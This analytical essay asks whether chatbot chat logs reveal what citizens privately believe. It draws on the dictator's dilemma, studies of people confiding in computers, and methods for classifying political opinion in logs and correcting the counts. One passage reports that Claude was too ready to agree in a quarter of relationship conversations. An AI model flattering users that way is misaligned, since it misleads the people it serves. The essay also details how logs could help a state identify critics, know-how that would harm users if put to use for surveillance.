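# Private chatbot conversations as evidence of what citizens believe

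## Why rulers cannot find out what people think

Chatbots are programs that answer questions and requests in ordinary language. The company that runs one, its provider, usually stores each conversation as a chat log, which contains the user's words and the replies. People talk to chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages, their bosses and sometimes their governments, often in words they would not use in front of anyone they know. Chat logs may therefore show what people think when nobody seems to be listening, which governments have always had trouble finding out. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in dictatorships, where it is worst, and one of their standard cases is a speech in Bucharest.

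On 21 December 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, the leader of communist Romania, condemned an uprising in the western city of Timişoara from a balcony above Palace Square. More than a hundred thousand people stood below, mostly workers whom the authorities had forced to attend, according to The Caravan's *Editor's Pick*. The historian Maria Bucur says in the Center for History and New Media's *Scholar Interviews* that each workplace came to such rallies as a group with its party secretary, who handed out the placards and started the chants. Plain-clothes officers of the Securitate, the secret police, moved through the crowd. How much a person chanted, she says, depended on how close the secretary stood. This time the crowd went quiet as Ceauşescu spoke and then began to boo in front of the state television cameras, and he called "hallo, hallo" to settle them down. The cause of the commotion is disputed.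 The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989 (2013) reproduces an early report by a Bulgarian correspondent, who blamed tear gas and the resulting panic. Ceauşescu tried to speak from the balcony again the next day, then fled by helicopter at 12:06 pm, according to the Romanian public broadcaster's account on Google Arts and Culture, and on 25 December he and his wife were shot by a firing squad.

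Ceaușescu had some excuse for being surprised when the crowd booed him in 1989. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) recall in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* that tens of thousands of Romanians had cheered him in the same square in August 1968, when he denounced the Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia. From the balcony, the 1989 crowd must have looked much the same until the booing started. A ruler cannot learn what people think from applause he has ordered.

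### Public and private preferences

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the economist Timur Kuran. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from their public preference, the one they convey to others. Preference falsification means stating a public preference that differs from the private one because of perceived pressure, as when a worker chanted Ceauşescu's name beside the party secretary while hoping Ceauşescu would fall. A worker who stood silent at the back was engaging in self-censorship, which is milder.

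In Kuran's model, a citizen deciding which side to take in public weighs how other people will reward or punish him against the discomfort of betraying his own view. He ignores whether the government deserves to stay, because one voice among millions hardly affects whether it does. A government that most people privately detest can therefore have wide public support, and each person who detests it may think he is unusual, because he sees only what others show. If the opposition then appears to grow a little, for whatever reason, the boldest join it, which makes joining safer for the slightly less bold, and support that looked solid can collapse very fast.

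Both rulers and revolutionaries can fail to foresee a revolution, even when they have excellent sources and strong reasons to get it right. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study judged the Shah's position to be very secure. In June 1978 the Shah still thought the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the revolution from exile, told close associates that spring that the Shah would put it down.

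Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, described the problem from inside the palace. Dictators have enormous power over their people, Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observes, but no amount of force or money lets them know whether the population worships them or only performs the worship they command. His example is the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. The Greek cities that held musical contests took to sending him every prize, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. The dictator's dilemma is what follows when the stakes are higher than a lyre prize. Repression makes people hide their discontent, so the ruler who represses more knows less about the threats to him, and has more reason to be afraid. (Whether he is therefore less safe is another matter, since the police who frighten people into silence can also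 break up a revolt.)

Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who lived under communism, thinks that some autocracies have had wide and sincere support. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022), he calls the assumption that every dictator is secretly hated "pure ideology". But he argues that when people are not protesting, nobody can tell whether they are content or afraid. Even a popular dictator therefore cannot check whether his support is sincere.

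### The older instruments

Rulers have tried many ways of finding out what people think, and the usefulness of each depends on whether they want an aggregate estimate or individual identification. An aggregate estimate is a figure for a whole group, such as the share of citizens who oppose a price rise, and it requires no names. Individual identification means picking out the particular person who holds a view or poses a threat, such as a printer who runs off leaflets at night, and a national share doesn't help with that. A method can be good at one of these tasks and useless for the other, because an estimate can be accurate despite many errors about individuals if those errors cancel out, while a police file on one person has to be right about that person.

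Rulers use informers and secret police mainly to identify individuals, but have also wanted them to estimate public opinion. From the uprising of June 1953 until 1989, the East German Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, sent the party leadership secret reports on signs of opposition, real or supposed, as well as supply problems and the mood of the population, according to Daniela Münkel's foreword to Bispinck's *Die DDR im Blick der Stasi 1977*. Such mood reports are not based on a sample, so a reader cannot derive percentages from them. Officers' own opinions can also influence the reports. In one report on citizens who wanted to emigrate, the regime's loyal supporters call on the leadership to act quickly; the commentary in the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records, suggests that the cleverer Stasi officers were speaking for themselves. The reports can also reach a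 ruler's rivals. The day before the Politburo met to depose Erich Honecker in October 1989, the Stasi minister, Erich Mielke, sent a report on the worsening public mood to Honecker's challenger, Egon Krenz, according to another Stasi-Mediathek commentary.

The political scientist Martin Dimitrov, who has spent years in the archives of communist regimes, said in an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) that surveillance has a more basic flaw, which is that people may know they are being watched and feign loyalty. He puts more trust in complaint letters, because he says citizens who write to the authorities about housing or unpaid wages do not lie. That is a little strong, since an applicant for a flat has every reason to exaggerate the state of the old one, but applicants have no reason to feign satisfaction. Officials in communist Bulgaria analysed complaints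 in bulk, and *What the Party Wanted to Know* (Dimitrov, 2014) argues that this, rather than elections, was the main way the party followed public trust. But the letters came from identifiable people, and complaints on strictly political matters brought repercussions, so people wrote about pensions and repairs instead. The volume of letters also fell as the East European regimes neared collapse. Party insiders correctly read the decline as lost trust, but it meant that the angriest citizens were dropping out of the record. This is selection bias, error that arises because the people or statements recorded differ systematically from the population of interest.

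Modern versions of the petition have a related defect. When a ruler chooses the questions, much of what he hears reflects his own choices. *Dialogue with the Dictator* (Chapman, 2024) studies President Putin's televised call-in show, "Direct Line", as an example of participation in which the regime controls both the channel and the content.

In principle, elections with a secret ballot let a ruler estimate his overall support without revealing how any individual voted. Managed elections make this estimate unreliable. Przeworski points out that when communist governments produced turnouts of 99% on single-list ballots, they displayed their power to coerce but learned nothing about their support. Letting some opposition onto the ballot makes the result more informative, but the ruler then has to work out how much of his vote came from coercion or manipulation, and he may lose. Gehlbach and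 colleagues cite Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile, who both had to step down after votes they had allowed.

Internal polls are also meant to measure public opinion as a whole. East Germany had a polling institute attached to the party's Central Committee, which ZZF Potsdam, a centre for contemporary history, lists among its sources on East German opinion. The weakness of such polls is that respondents cannot verify a promise of anonymity from someone who works for the state. Gehlbach and colleagues assume in their model that under heavy repression a ruler distrusts opinion polls and even private talks with old acquaintances, which seems about right.

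Governments can monitor social media both to measure opinion and to identify opponents, since posts can be counted and traced to accounts. But people write posts for others to see, so counting them measures the preferences people express publicly. Posts are also an unclear guide to intentions. Chinese authorities read social media messages on a vast scale but still employ a great many human informers. Dimitrov attributes this to automatically collected material often leaving it unclear whether a person has subversive intentions. East German, Soviet and Bulgarian officials had the same problem earlier. They collected anti-regime jokes, and one Bulgarian state security report even covered people's dreams, but nobody could say how dangerous a person who told a joke was.

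Dimitrov thinks scholars have made too much of the dilemma. He argues that a communist regime could find out how unpopular it was if it invested enough over enough years, and that Bulgaria's did. Its leaders in the 1980s had excellent information and foresaw the events of 1989, but they lacked the money to buy people off, and people no longer feared them enough for targeted repression to work. Aleksandar Matovski (2024), in his review *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, adds that the men who brought down the Bulgarian leader, Todor Zhivkov, found the courage to do so only after reading security reports on popular discontent. This evidence is strong for Bulgaria because it comes from the regime's own files, but it does not show that Ceauşescu knew how unpopular he was. A leadership can also know that discontent is rising without knowing how many people will act on it on a given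 day. Still, the claim that rulers cannot find out what people think is best read as meaning that they cannot do so cheaply, precisely or in good time.

### Milder cases

Elected governments have the same problem in a weaker form. They hold real secret ballots, but only every few years and on whole packages of policy, and in between they rely on polls. Most people whom pollsters contact never answer, and those who do may differ from the rest in ways that weighting by age or region cannot correct. Social pressure also leads some people to hide their views, as fear of the police does elsewhere. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* reports on confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, 88% of whom said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically.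 Because the question was whether students had ever done this, the figure counts even those who did it once in a minor way. People who shade their views to please others may also do so in interviews.

Flattery causes the same problem in firms. An employee whose pay and promotion depend on a manager will praise the manager's plan, and a promise of anonymity in a staff survey does not much reassure a team of six. Employees who speak honestly risk a stalled career rather than prison, so they presumably tell more of the truth than a ruler's subjects do. But an executive who hears only good news about a failing product has the same problem as Nero, and would also like a source that does not depend on what people are willing to say to his face.

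### What a chat log adds

A chat log contains the user's prompts, the chatbot's replies, and data such as the account and the time. Much of this resembles records companies already hold, but the combination is unusual.

People write social media posts with an audience in mind. Search queries have no audience, but they contain very little, so someone who types "emigrate to Canada" may be a dissident, a bored student or a novelist. A message to a friend can be long and frank, but the friend may disapprove, gossip or inform on the sender. A chatbot conversation can feel as private as a search, because no person appears to be on the other end, and it can be as detailed as a message to a friend. Users supply background to get better answers, and follow-up questions draw out reasons they might never have volunteered.

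Suppose a nurse in a one-party state asks a chatbot to help her write to the hospital director about missing supplies. She explains which drugs have run out and whom she blames, then asks how hospitals work abroad and whether it would be safe to sign the letter with two colleagues. An older regime would have had the letter in one office and any overheard opinion of the health minister in another. The chatbot provider has both in one file, along with her discarded drafts, and may hold millions of such files in the same searchable form.

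A citizen's chatbot log may misrepresent her beliefs, because people ask chatbots to argue positions they reject. Heavy users may also differ from people who never use chatbots. And the idea of a private preference assumes a settled opinion, which some people may not have. Przeworski retells a Polish joke about a party meeting where everyone except Comrade Kowalski has endorsed the secretary's speech on American imperialism. Pressed for his opinion, Kowalski says he has one but does not know whether he agrees with it. A long conversation might reveal this uncertainty, which a ballot never could. But the chatbot's replies might also sway him, and the log would then record an opinion he did not have before the conversation.

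Chat logs can show a ruler both how many people hold an opinion and who they are. A secret ballot provides only the totals, while an informer can name individuals but can't say how common their views are. With chat logs, an analyst can count opinions across millions of conversations, and anyone who can see the account data can trace those opinions to individual users. Could a government or a firm use these records to learn what a population really thinks, and would people keep confiding in chatbots once they knew the records were being used this way?

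## What people tell chatbots

Chat logs can reveal private preferences only if people are candid with chatbots. Candour here means the degree to which what people tell a chatbot matches what they think. Psychologists began studying candour towards computers in the late 1960s, when hospitals and researchers first tried computerised interviews and questionnaires.

### Experiments on confiding in computers

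*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 in which people answered personal questions either on a computer or by an older method, such as a paper form or face-to-face interview. People disclosed more on the computer, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, or 0.21 without six experiments that had outlying results. Both differences are fairly small. The gap was much wider when the alternative was a face-to-face interview (0.62) than when it was a paper form (0.20), so most of the gain seems to come from removing the interviewer. It was also wider for sensitive questions, such as those about crime or mental health, than for bland ones.

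Weisband and Kiesler offer two explanations. People facing a screen see no signs of disapproval, so they worry less about looking good and may feel that their answers "disappear" into the machine. Alternatively, people may not have understood computers well enough to see the risk. The effect shrank as computers became familiar, from 0.63 in studies up to 1982 to a much lower figure in the early 1990s, which fits the second explanation. But the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better than other adults.

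In 2014 Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested the fear of judgement more directly in *It's Only a Computer*. They recruited 239 people through the classified-ads site Craigslist for a spoken health interview with an animated woman on a screen. They told some participants that a computer program controlled her, and others that a colleague in another room controlled her and could see and hear them. In both groups, a program actually ran some of the interviews and a hidden person ran the rest. After exclusions, 145 people remained.

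Those who thought they were talking to a program reported less fear of being judged and described themselves less flatteringly. The paper gives effect sizes of 0.75 and 0.37, though its averages and standard errors put the first nearer 0.4. Who actually ran the interview made no difference to either result. One participant who knew people were listening complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." These measures capture how people felt about disclosing. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that the team's journal article also found that people disclosed more openly when they thought only the computer was listening.

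People seem to fear judgement in the moment. Gratch and colleagues cite an older survey technique in which respondents write their answers on a sheet and seal it in an envelope, so that the interviewer never sees them. People answer more honestly this way, although they know that somebody will open the envelope later. A stored chat is similar, because no person shows disapproval while the user types, and anyone at the company or the police station who reads the chat does so afterwards.

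Of these experiments, a later study of American service members comes closest to showing people confiding in the state. Their answers to the official questionnaire after a deployment go on their military health records, and some fear they will lose a posting if they admit to symptoms of trauma. Open Minds' *Virtual Interviewer Helps Veterans Disclose Post Traumatic Stress Disorder* reports that an animated interviewer helped them to disclose symptoms. However, one part of the study had only 29 participants and also compared the official questionnaire with an anonymous version, so anonymity may partly explain the result.

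### How much of it is personal

Chatbot companies' own studies suggest that most use is impersonal. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Anthropic, which runs the chatbot Claude, got a similar result in 2025 from about 4.5 million conversations. According to ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support*, people sought emotional support or personal advice in 2.9% of them, and companionship or role-play in fewer than 0.5%.

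Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. These made up about 6% of a sample of a million. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money. The 2.9% figure uses a different definition, so the difference between it and 6% does not show that people confided more in chatbots between the two studies.

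All these figures come from sorting conversations by purpose, which hides much of what a reader of the logs would learn. A woman who lists her symptoms and asks what a new medicine does has told the chatbot something private, but her conversation counts as information-seeking. Another study called *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) shows how common this pattern is. The researchers paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. One of the researchers then read 400 conversations that a program had classified as mainly expressing feelings or reflections. Hardly any consisted only of emotion. A Nigerian user had paid a huge sum to an online seller who then went silent, and asked what to do. A user in India described a long-distance relationship at length before asking whether the age gap was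 acceptable there. People disclosed the details because the chatbot could not give a useful answer without them.

The share of conversations that the classifier labelled expressive rose from a few percent to about a fifth in every country over three years. Among 449 long-standing users, 81% became more expressive between their first months and their last. The trend is more believable than the level, because when a researcher checked a sample by hand, only 35% of the conversations labelled expressive actually were, and the classifier had missed 22% of the expressive ones. According to Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, correcting for errors on that scale would lower the share from a fifth to roughly a tenth, close to the 11% of messages that OpenAI's study classed as expressive. But many of the mislabelled conversations did contain a personal disclosure alongside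 a request, and these are also relevant to someone who wants to know what people confide.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) counted disclosures of personal information in 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in the same four countries. A language model flagged 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information, and the typical user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. The model then sorted the flagged messages into twenty categories, some of which appear below. The right-hand column converts the shares to a percentage of all messages.

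| What the message discloses | Share of flagged messages | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Family life and relationships | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Religion | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Political views | 1.5% | 0.5% |
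| Sexual orientation | 0.1% | 0.04% |

People mention their work, moods and money far more often than their politics. The shares in the table add up to 100%, so each message apparently went into a single category. A complaint about unpaid wages at a state factory may well have gone under work or money, so the table could understate politics somewhat.

Estimates for health depend heavily on whether messages or conversations are counted, and on what qualifies as health information. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports explicit personal health information in about 21% of roughly 179,000 ChatGPT conversations, again from these four countries. That is far above the 1.3% in the table, partly because a conversation counts if any one of its messages contains a disclosure. The 21% also includes conversations in which people gave their age or occupation to get better fitness advice.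 Highly sensitive details, such as a stigmatised condition or the name of a hospital, appeared in 3.6% of conversations.

Results from richer countries look similar. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 825,000 exchanges from 300 regular users in the United States and four European countries, who used their rights under European data-protection law to obtain their chat histories. Health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%) were the most common topics. Over time, participants disclosed personal data more often and disclosed more kinds of it, and by mid-2025 most had disclosed some.

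One advantage of donated chat histories is that people wrote them before they knew a researcher would read them. But donors choose whether to take part, and someone whose chats could get him arrested is unlikely to share them for a few dollars. Both of Garimella's studies also recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, so they may share many of the same users.

### How much of it is political

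Zu looked for politics in 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. The largest, WildChat, comes from free ChatGPT services whose users agreed to the release of their conversations. Zu defines politics broadly enough to include a question about a benefits form as well as one about an election. Even so, only 3.3% of WildChat conversations touched on politics, and the user took a position in only 8.2% of those. Users therefore stated a political view in about 0.27% of WildChat conversations, or one in 370.

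Most political messages are practical requests. Across the three collections, 64.7% ask for information or an explanation, 13.0% ask for help with writing, and 11.8% ask the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Opinion and argument make up 9.4%. A request to draft a speech against a tax doesn't show that the user opposes the tax, and Zu warns against treating such prompts as ready-made data on attitudes.

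Political opinions are more common in ShareChat, another of the collections, which consists of conversations that users chose to make public through a link. Of these conversations, 18.7% were political, and 27.8% of the political ones contained a stance, more than three times the rate in WildChat. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people saved their political opinions for private conversations. It suggests that many people see little point in telling a machine whom they support but do see a point in telling other people.

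Events can change how much opinion people express to chatbots. Zu compared conversations from just before and just after the Associated Press called the American presidential election for Donald Trump on 6 November 2024. Political conversations among American users became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while those among users elsewhere did not. A sample of logs from that week would have contained more declared opinion than one from an ordinary month.

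Evidence from authoritarian countries is thin. In WildChat, politics came up in 4.0% of conversations from authoritarian countries and 3.1% of those from free ones. Requests for information were also more common in the more restricted countries. Zu suggests that people may use a chatbot in place of news that is censored or distrusted. It seems at least as likely that the few users from closed countries were unusually interested in politics, since they had found a public service built on a foreign chatbot and agreed to the release of what they wrote. None of the collections came from a chatbot run by a domestic company under an authoritarian government, the kind of service whose logs a ruler could most easily read.

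WildChat users may also have held back because they knew others could read their chats. The donated histories help check this because people wrote them without that warning. Political views appeared in 0.5% of the donated messages. The two figures use different units and definitions, but both are very low.

### Confiding in a service one distrusts

People's stated attitudes to privacy do not reliably predict what they disclose. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) used the answers of 1,000 people from five earlier surveys to test whether language models could predict what people choose to share. The best model matched only 40.4% of the answers. A person's stated attitude was often not the most useful clue, because people who say they are worried about privacy may share things anyway.

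Many people disclose a good deal to services they do not trust. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average the users doubted that their conversations would stay private. Yet 47.0% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, and 35.3% said they discussed their personal finances. At least 29% therefore both reported discussing health and considered chatbot conversations sensitive. They may consider the conversations sensitive because of what they have disclosed in them. It is more surprising that people keep disclosing such information when they expect it to leak.

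People tell chatbots private things partly because they need help. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Someone with a lump and no doctor gets an answer at once, while any harm from the record of the conversation is uncertain and comes later. In interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, participants often described telling a chatbot things they would not tell another person. Those who knew more about how companies handle the data were not reliably more worried or more careful, so ignorance explains less of this openness than one might expect.

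People also have particular listeners in mind when they hide things. A man who conceals his drinking is usually hiding it from his wife, his boss or his doctor, and gives little thought to a stranger at a technology company who might one day read about it. Cotton (2026), in *Why the New Surveillance Doesn’t Feel Like Surveillance at All*, compares the chatbot to a maid who notices lipstick on her employer's collar because he does not think of her as a peer worth hiding it from. Cotton also observes that Americans have been cutting down and shooting roadside cameras that read licence plates, while millions of them confide in chatbots.

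This account works well for shameful secrets and badly for dangerous ones. A man who despises the president of a police state may not mind a stranger's opinion of him, but he has every reason to mind who opens the envelope. The experiments on computer interviews removed the fear of embarrassment, and nothing in them shows that a screen removes the fear of arrest. The American survey cannot settle this either. Tran and colleagues asked respondents to judge invented cases in which somebody passed on their chats, and it made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital, a technology company or a government agency. What mattered was whether the user had consented and whether someone had first anonymised the chats or removed personal details. People who live under a government that jails its critics would presumably care more about the recipient. (Whether they stop asking certain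 questions once they think the state is reading is a separate matter.)

Chat logs are therefore likely to be most candid about worries, health, money and everyday grievances. Someone asking a chatbot how to get a pension paid has as little reason to pretend to be satisfied as the people who wrote complaint letters in communist Bulgaria. None of these studies counts grievances separately. The closest figure is for government services, which accounted for about 18.7% of the political conversations in WildChat, or about 0.6% of all conversations there, and not all of those would be complaints.

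People can be candid about a grievance and still be unfair. Anthropic reports that Claude was too ready to agree in 25% of conversations about relationships, where people sometimes gave a lot of one-sided detail. A chatbot may also agree too readily with a user who has a grudge against the housing office, and he may sound surer of his case at the end of the chat than at the start.

Explicit political allegiance is the information most likely to be missing from the logs, although an analyst may be able to infer some of it from other things people write. The Bulgarian letters had the same gap. Users who do declare an allegiance would be a poor sample of the population, because they probably include too many people recently stirred up by an election and too few who expected trouble for what they said.

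## How beliefs are inferred from chat logs

Suppose a ministry holds a year of chat logs and wants to know what share of citizens disapprove of the government. Its analyst would select the relevant conversations and have a language model, the kind of program that underlies chatbots, classify the opinion in each. She would then correct the count for the classifier's mistakes and weight the result so that the users resemble the population, which requires knowing their age, sex and region. Pollsters do much the same with survey answers, except that they choose whom to ask and what to ask.

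### Finding and reading political conversations

Keyword searches are a poor way to find political conversations. Zu's keyword list caught only about half of the conversations in the public chatbot collections that a language model had classed as political, and flagged many others by mistake. For the main analysis, Zu used a permissive screen and then had two language models read every message that passed it.

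Few conversations contain a usable political opinion. At the WildChat rate of one in 370, a million conversations would yield about 2,700, on subjects from immigration to foreign wars. A large provider would still have plenty, since OpenAI reported 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in mid-2025. But analysts have to count people rather than conversations, because a few heavy users with a grievance could supply much of the apparent opinion. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which also uses WildChat, notes that heavy users dominate the collection. Politics came up in 2.6% of WildChat conversations with a single user message and in 12.4% of those with eleven or more.

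The classifier's instructions determine what counts as an opinion. Zu told the models to score only positions that the user personally expressed, on a scale from strongly left to strongly right, and to give no score to neutral questions or requests to process a document. Human coders and the main model agreed 85% of the time on whether a message was political, but only 64% of the time on what the user was trying to do. For the left–right scores, Zu reports how well the two models agreed with each other, which would not reveal mistakes that both make.

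Language models can make such mistakes too. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which people had labelled "against". One model labelled 27.9% of the tweets "against" and the other two 43.9%. All three misclassified strong opinions as neutral. The results also depended on the instructions. One model's figure fell from 43.9% to 37.1% when a reminder about safety and fairness was added, and rose to 53.9% when it could reason before answering. These models are tiny by current standards, and better ones exist. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions of the Israel–Gaza war, reports that a language model agreed with a human annotator 87% of the time, although there was only one annotator and sarcasm remained a problem. Still, a ruler who relied on a classifier with the bias Kotte found would think the public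 was calmer than it was.

### When a prompt is not a belief

Even a classifier that interpreted every sentence correctly would misjudge some users, because people write prompts to get something done. A student might ask for three arguments in favour of collective farming for an essay. Learning and education was the most common use of ChatGPT among the people who donated their histories to Karnam and colleagues, at 71%. A novelist might write a fascist mayor's speech in the first person, a debater might ask for the best case against his own side, and a press officer might draft a defence of a reform she privately thinks is foolish. Two people who share an account might also vote for different parties.

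The wording of a prompt may not show whether the user is expressing a belief or doing something else, such as homework or fiction. One user in the histories that Zaman and Garimella studied wrote "I am a Bird. I am a fruit" as part of a riddle. Sometimes the rest of the conversation helps, for example when a student mentions a teacher. Discarding everything that looks like homework or fiction might remove some of the most candid prompts, because people in a police state have good reason to present a real question as research for a novel.

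Errors in inferring users' beliefs from chat logs are hard to measure. Researchers usually test a classifier by comparing its labels with those of human readers, but the readers may make the same mistakes. If a student asks a chatbot for an essay defending a policy, for example, a reader who sees only the prompt may also take that position for the student's own. A better test is to ask users what they think and compare their answers with the labels.

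### Inferring politics from other subjects

People rarely tell a chatbot whom they support, so an analyst might try to infer it from what they say about other things. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested this on public discussions, not chatbot logs. They used posts from 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and from 1,992 Reddit users whose comments were popular in one of two partisan forums. They removed the comments from those two forums. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, predicted each user's party and gave each prediction a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

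The study measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases that are found. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing between two equally common parties scores about 0.5. Given a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. Scores rose when the researchers combined many texts by the same person, especially when they kept only the model's highest-confidence predictions.

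| GPT-4o's score per user, using its most confident guesses | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| From non-political discussions | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| From political discussions | 0.750 | 0.829 |

On Reddit, the model could infer a person's party from non-political talk almost as well as from political talk. A score of 0.8 means that it assigned roughly one person in five to the wrong party. Party was nearly as easy to infer from arguments about religion as from arguments about politics, but harder to infer from talk about sport, fashion and films. Cultural clues included mentions of Tesla in discussions of cars and of Taylor Swift in discussions of music.

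Inferring party from these Reddit posts was easier than the task a ruler would face. Everyone in the sample had already shown which side they were on, and the models had to choose between two parties, with no option for people who dislike both or do not care. All the users were writing in English about American life, where party is linked to many other tastes. A model may have learned much less about which singers or cars go with discontent in a one-party state. People on Reddit also write partly to impress others who share their views, a motive that is absent when someone asks a chatbot a practical question about a boiler.

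Zaman and Garimella ran a similar test on real chat logs. In a survey, 212 of their donors in India had said how they voted in the 2024 general election. A language model read each donor's ChatGPT history, excluding messages in which donors stated their age, religion or similar details, and guessed whether the donor had voted for the ruling party, the main opposition or another party. It scored 0.52, about the same as a program that always guessed "ruling party" would score if two-thirds of the donors had voted for that party. Newer systems have overtaken the open model used in the test, and a provider could use the complete log, so 0.52 is not an upper limit. But this test is more relevant than the Reddit one, and its result is much weaker.

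### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier that makes mistakes can still give a good aggregate estimate if the analyst knows how often it makes each kind. She needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people who hold the opinion whom the classifier correctly labels as holding it. Specificity is the share of people who do not hold it whom the classifier correctly leaves unlabelled. The share it reports is made up of the holders it catches and the non-holders it labels by mistake:

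observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and applies it to language models. Another of Kotte's results shows why it is needed. One model correctly estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hate speech, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the rest. Suppose a classifier with the same error rates looked for an opinion that only 10% of people hold. It would correctly flag 6.8% of the population and wrongly flag another 21.5%, so it would report about 28%. The formula recovers the true share: (0.284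 + 0.761 − 1) / (0.684 + 0.761 − 1) is about 0.10. Without this correction, counts generally overstate how many people hold rare opinions and understate how many hold very common ones. The correction fixes only the total, so police using the classifier to find rare dissidents would still get all the false positives.

The analyst estimates sensitivity and specificity from a hand-labelled sample. With a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and an observed share of 30%, Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples are enough to narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points. The method works less well with poor classifiers. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result becomes unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The method can also overestimate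 rare opinions. In simulations for *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), which used the formula to estimate how many people had had Covid, the estimates were too high when the true share was 5% or less and specificity was 95% or less, largely because the method replaces negative estimates with zero.

Correcting a prevalence estimate for classifier error can easily produce a negative number. Zu's classifier for political messages had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 79.3% on 3,000 hand-coded messages. Applying the correction to the 3.3% of WildChat conversations that were political, which Zu does not do, gives minus 24%. This is probably because the hand-coded sample was not typical. About 43% of its messages were political, and the rest were probably much closer to politics than an ordinary request for computer code. To avoid the problem, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy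 Violating Content* (2026) recommends drawing the hand-labelled sample in the same way as the sample used for the estimate.

Error rates can also vary between groups and over time. If a classifier misses complaints written in a regional dialect, that region will look loyal. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) therefore includes a method that measures errors separately in each group. *Whose Side Are You On?* applied a version of the correction to Reddit and acknowledges that it assumes error rates stay roughly stable as people's style and topics change. That assumption would be risky in a country where people keep inventing new nicknames for the president to evade censors.

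### Who talks about politics

Correcting for classifier errors gives a better estimate of what people in the sample said, but it doesn't account for people who said nothing. For example, suppose 300 out of 1,000 chatbot users disapprove of the government, and 30% of these critics mention politics, compared with 10% of the other users. The logs would then contain political messages from 90 critics and 70 other users. Even if the classifier made no mistakes, critics would be 56% of the users who mention politics, though they are only 30% of all users.

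Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting. If young people are over-represented, each young person counts for less. This helps little here, for example when the same users fall into two equally large age groups, with more critics among the young.

| Age group | Share of all users | Critics among all users | Critics among political users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 40% | 67% |
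| 40 and over | 50% | 20% | 43% |
| Everyone | 100% | 30% | 56% |

If the analyst gives each age group its proper weight of one half, her estimate falls from 56% to 55%. Weighting by age assumes that young people who talk about politics have the same opinions as young people who do not, and in this example they don't. Also weighting by sex, income and region would help only if, among people alike in all these respects, critics were no more likely than others to raise politics. The estimate can also be too low. If fear made critics only a third as likely as others to raise politics, they would make up 12.5% of the political users.

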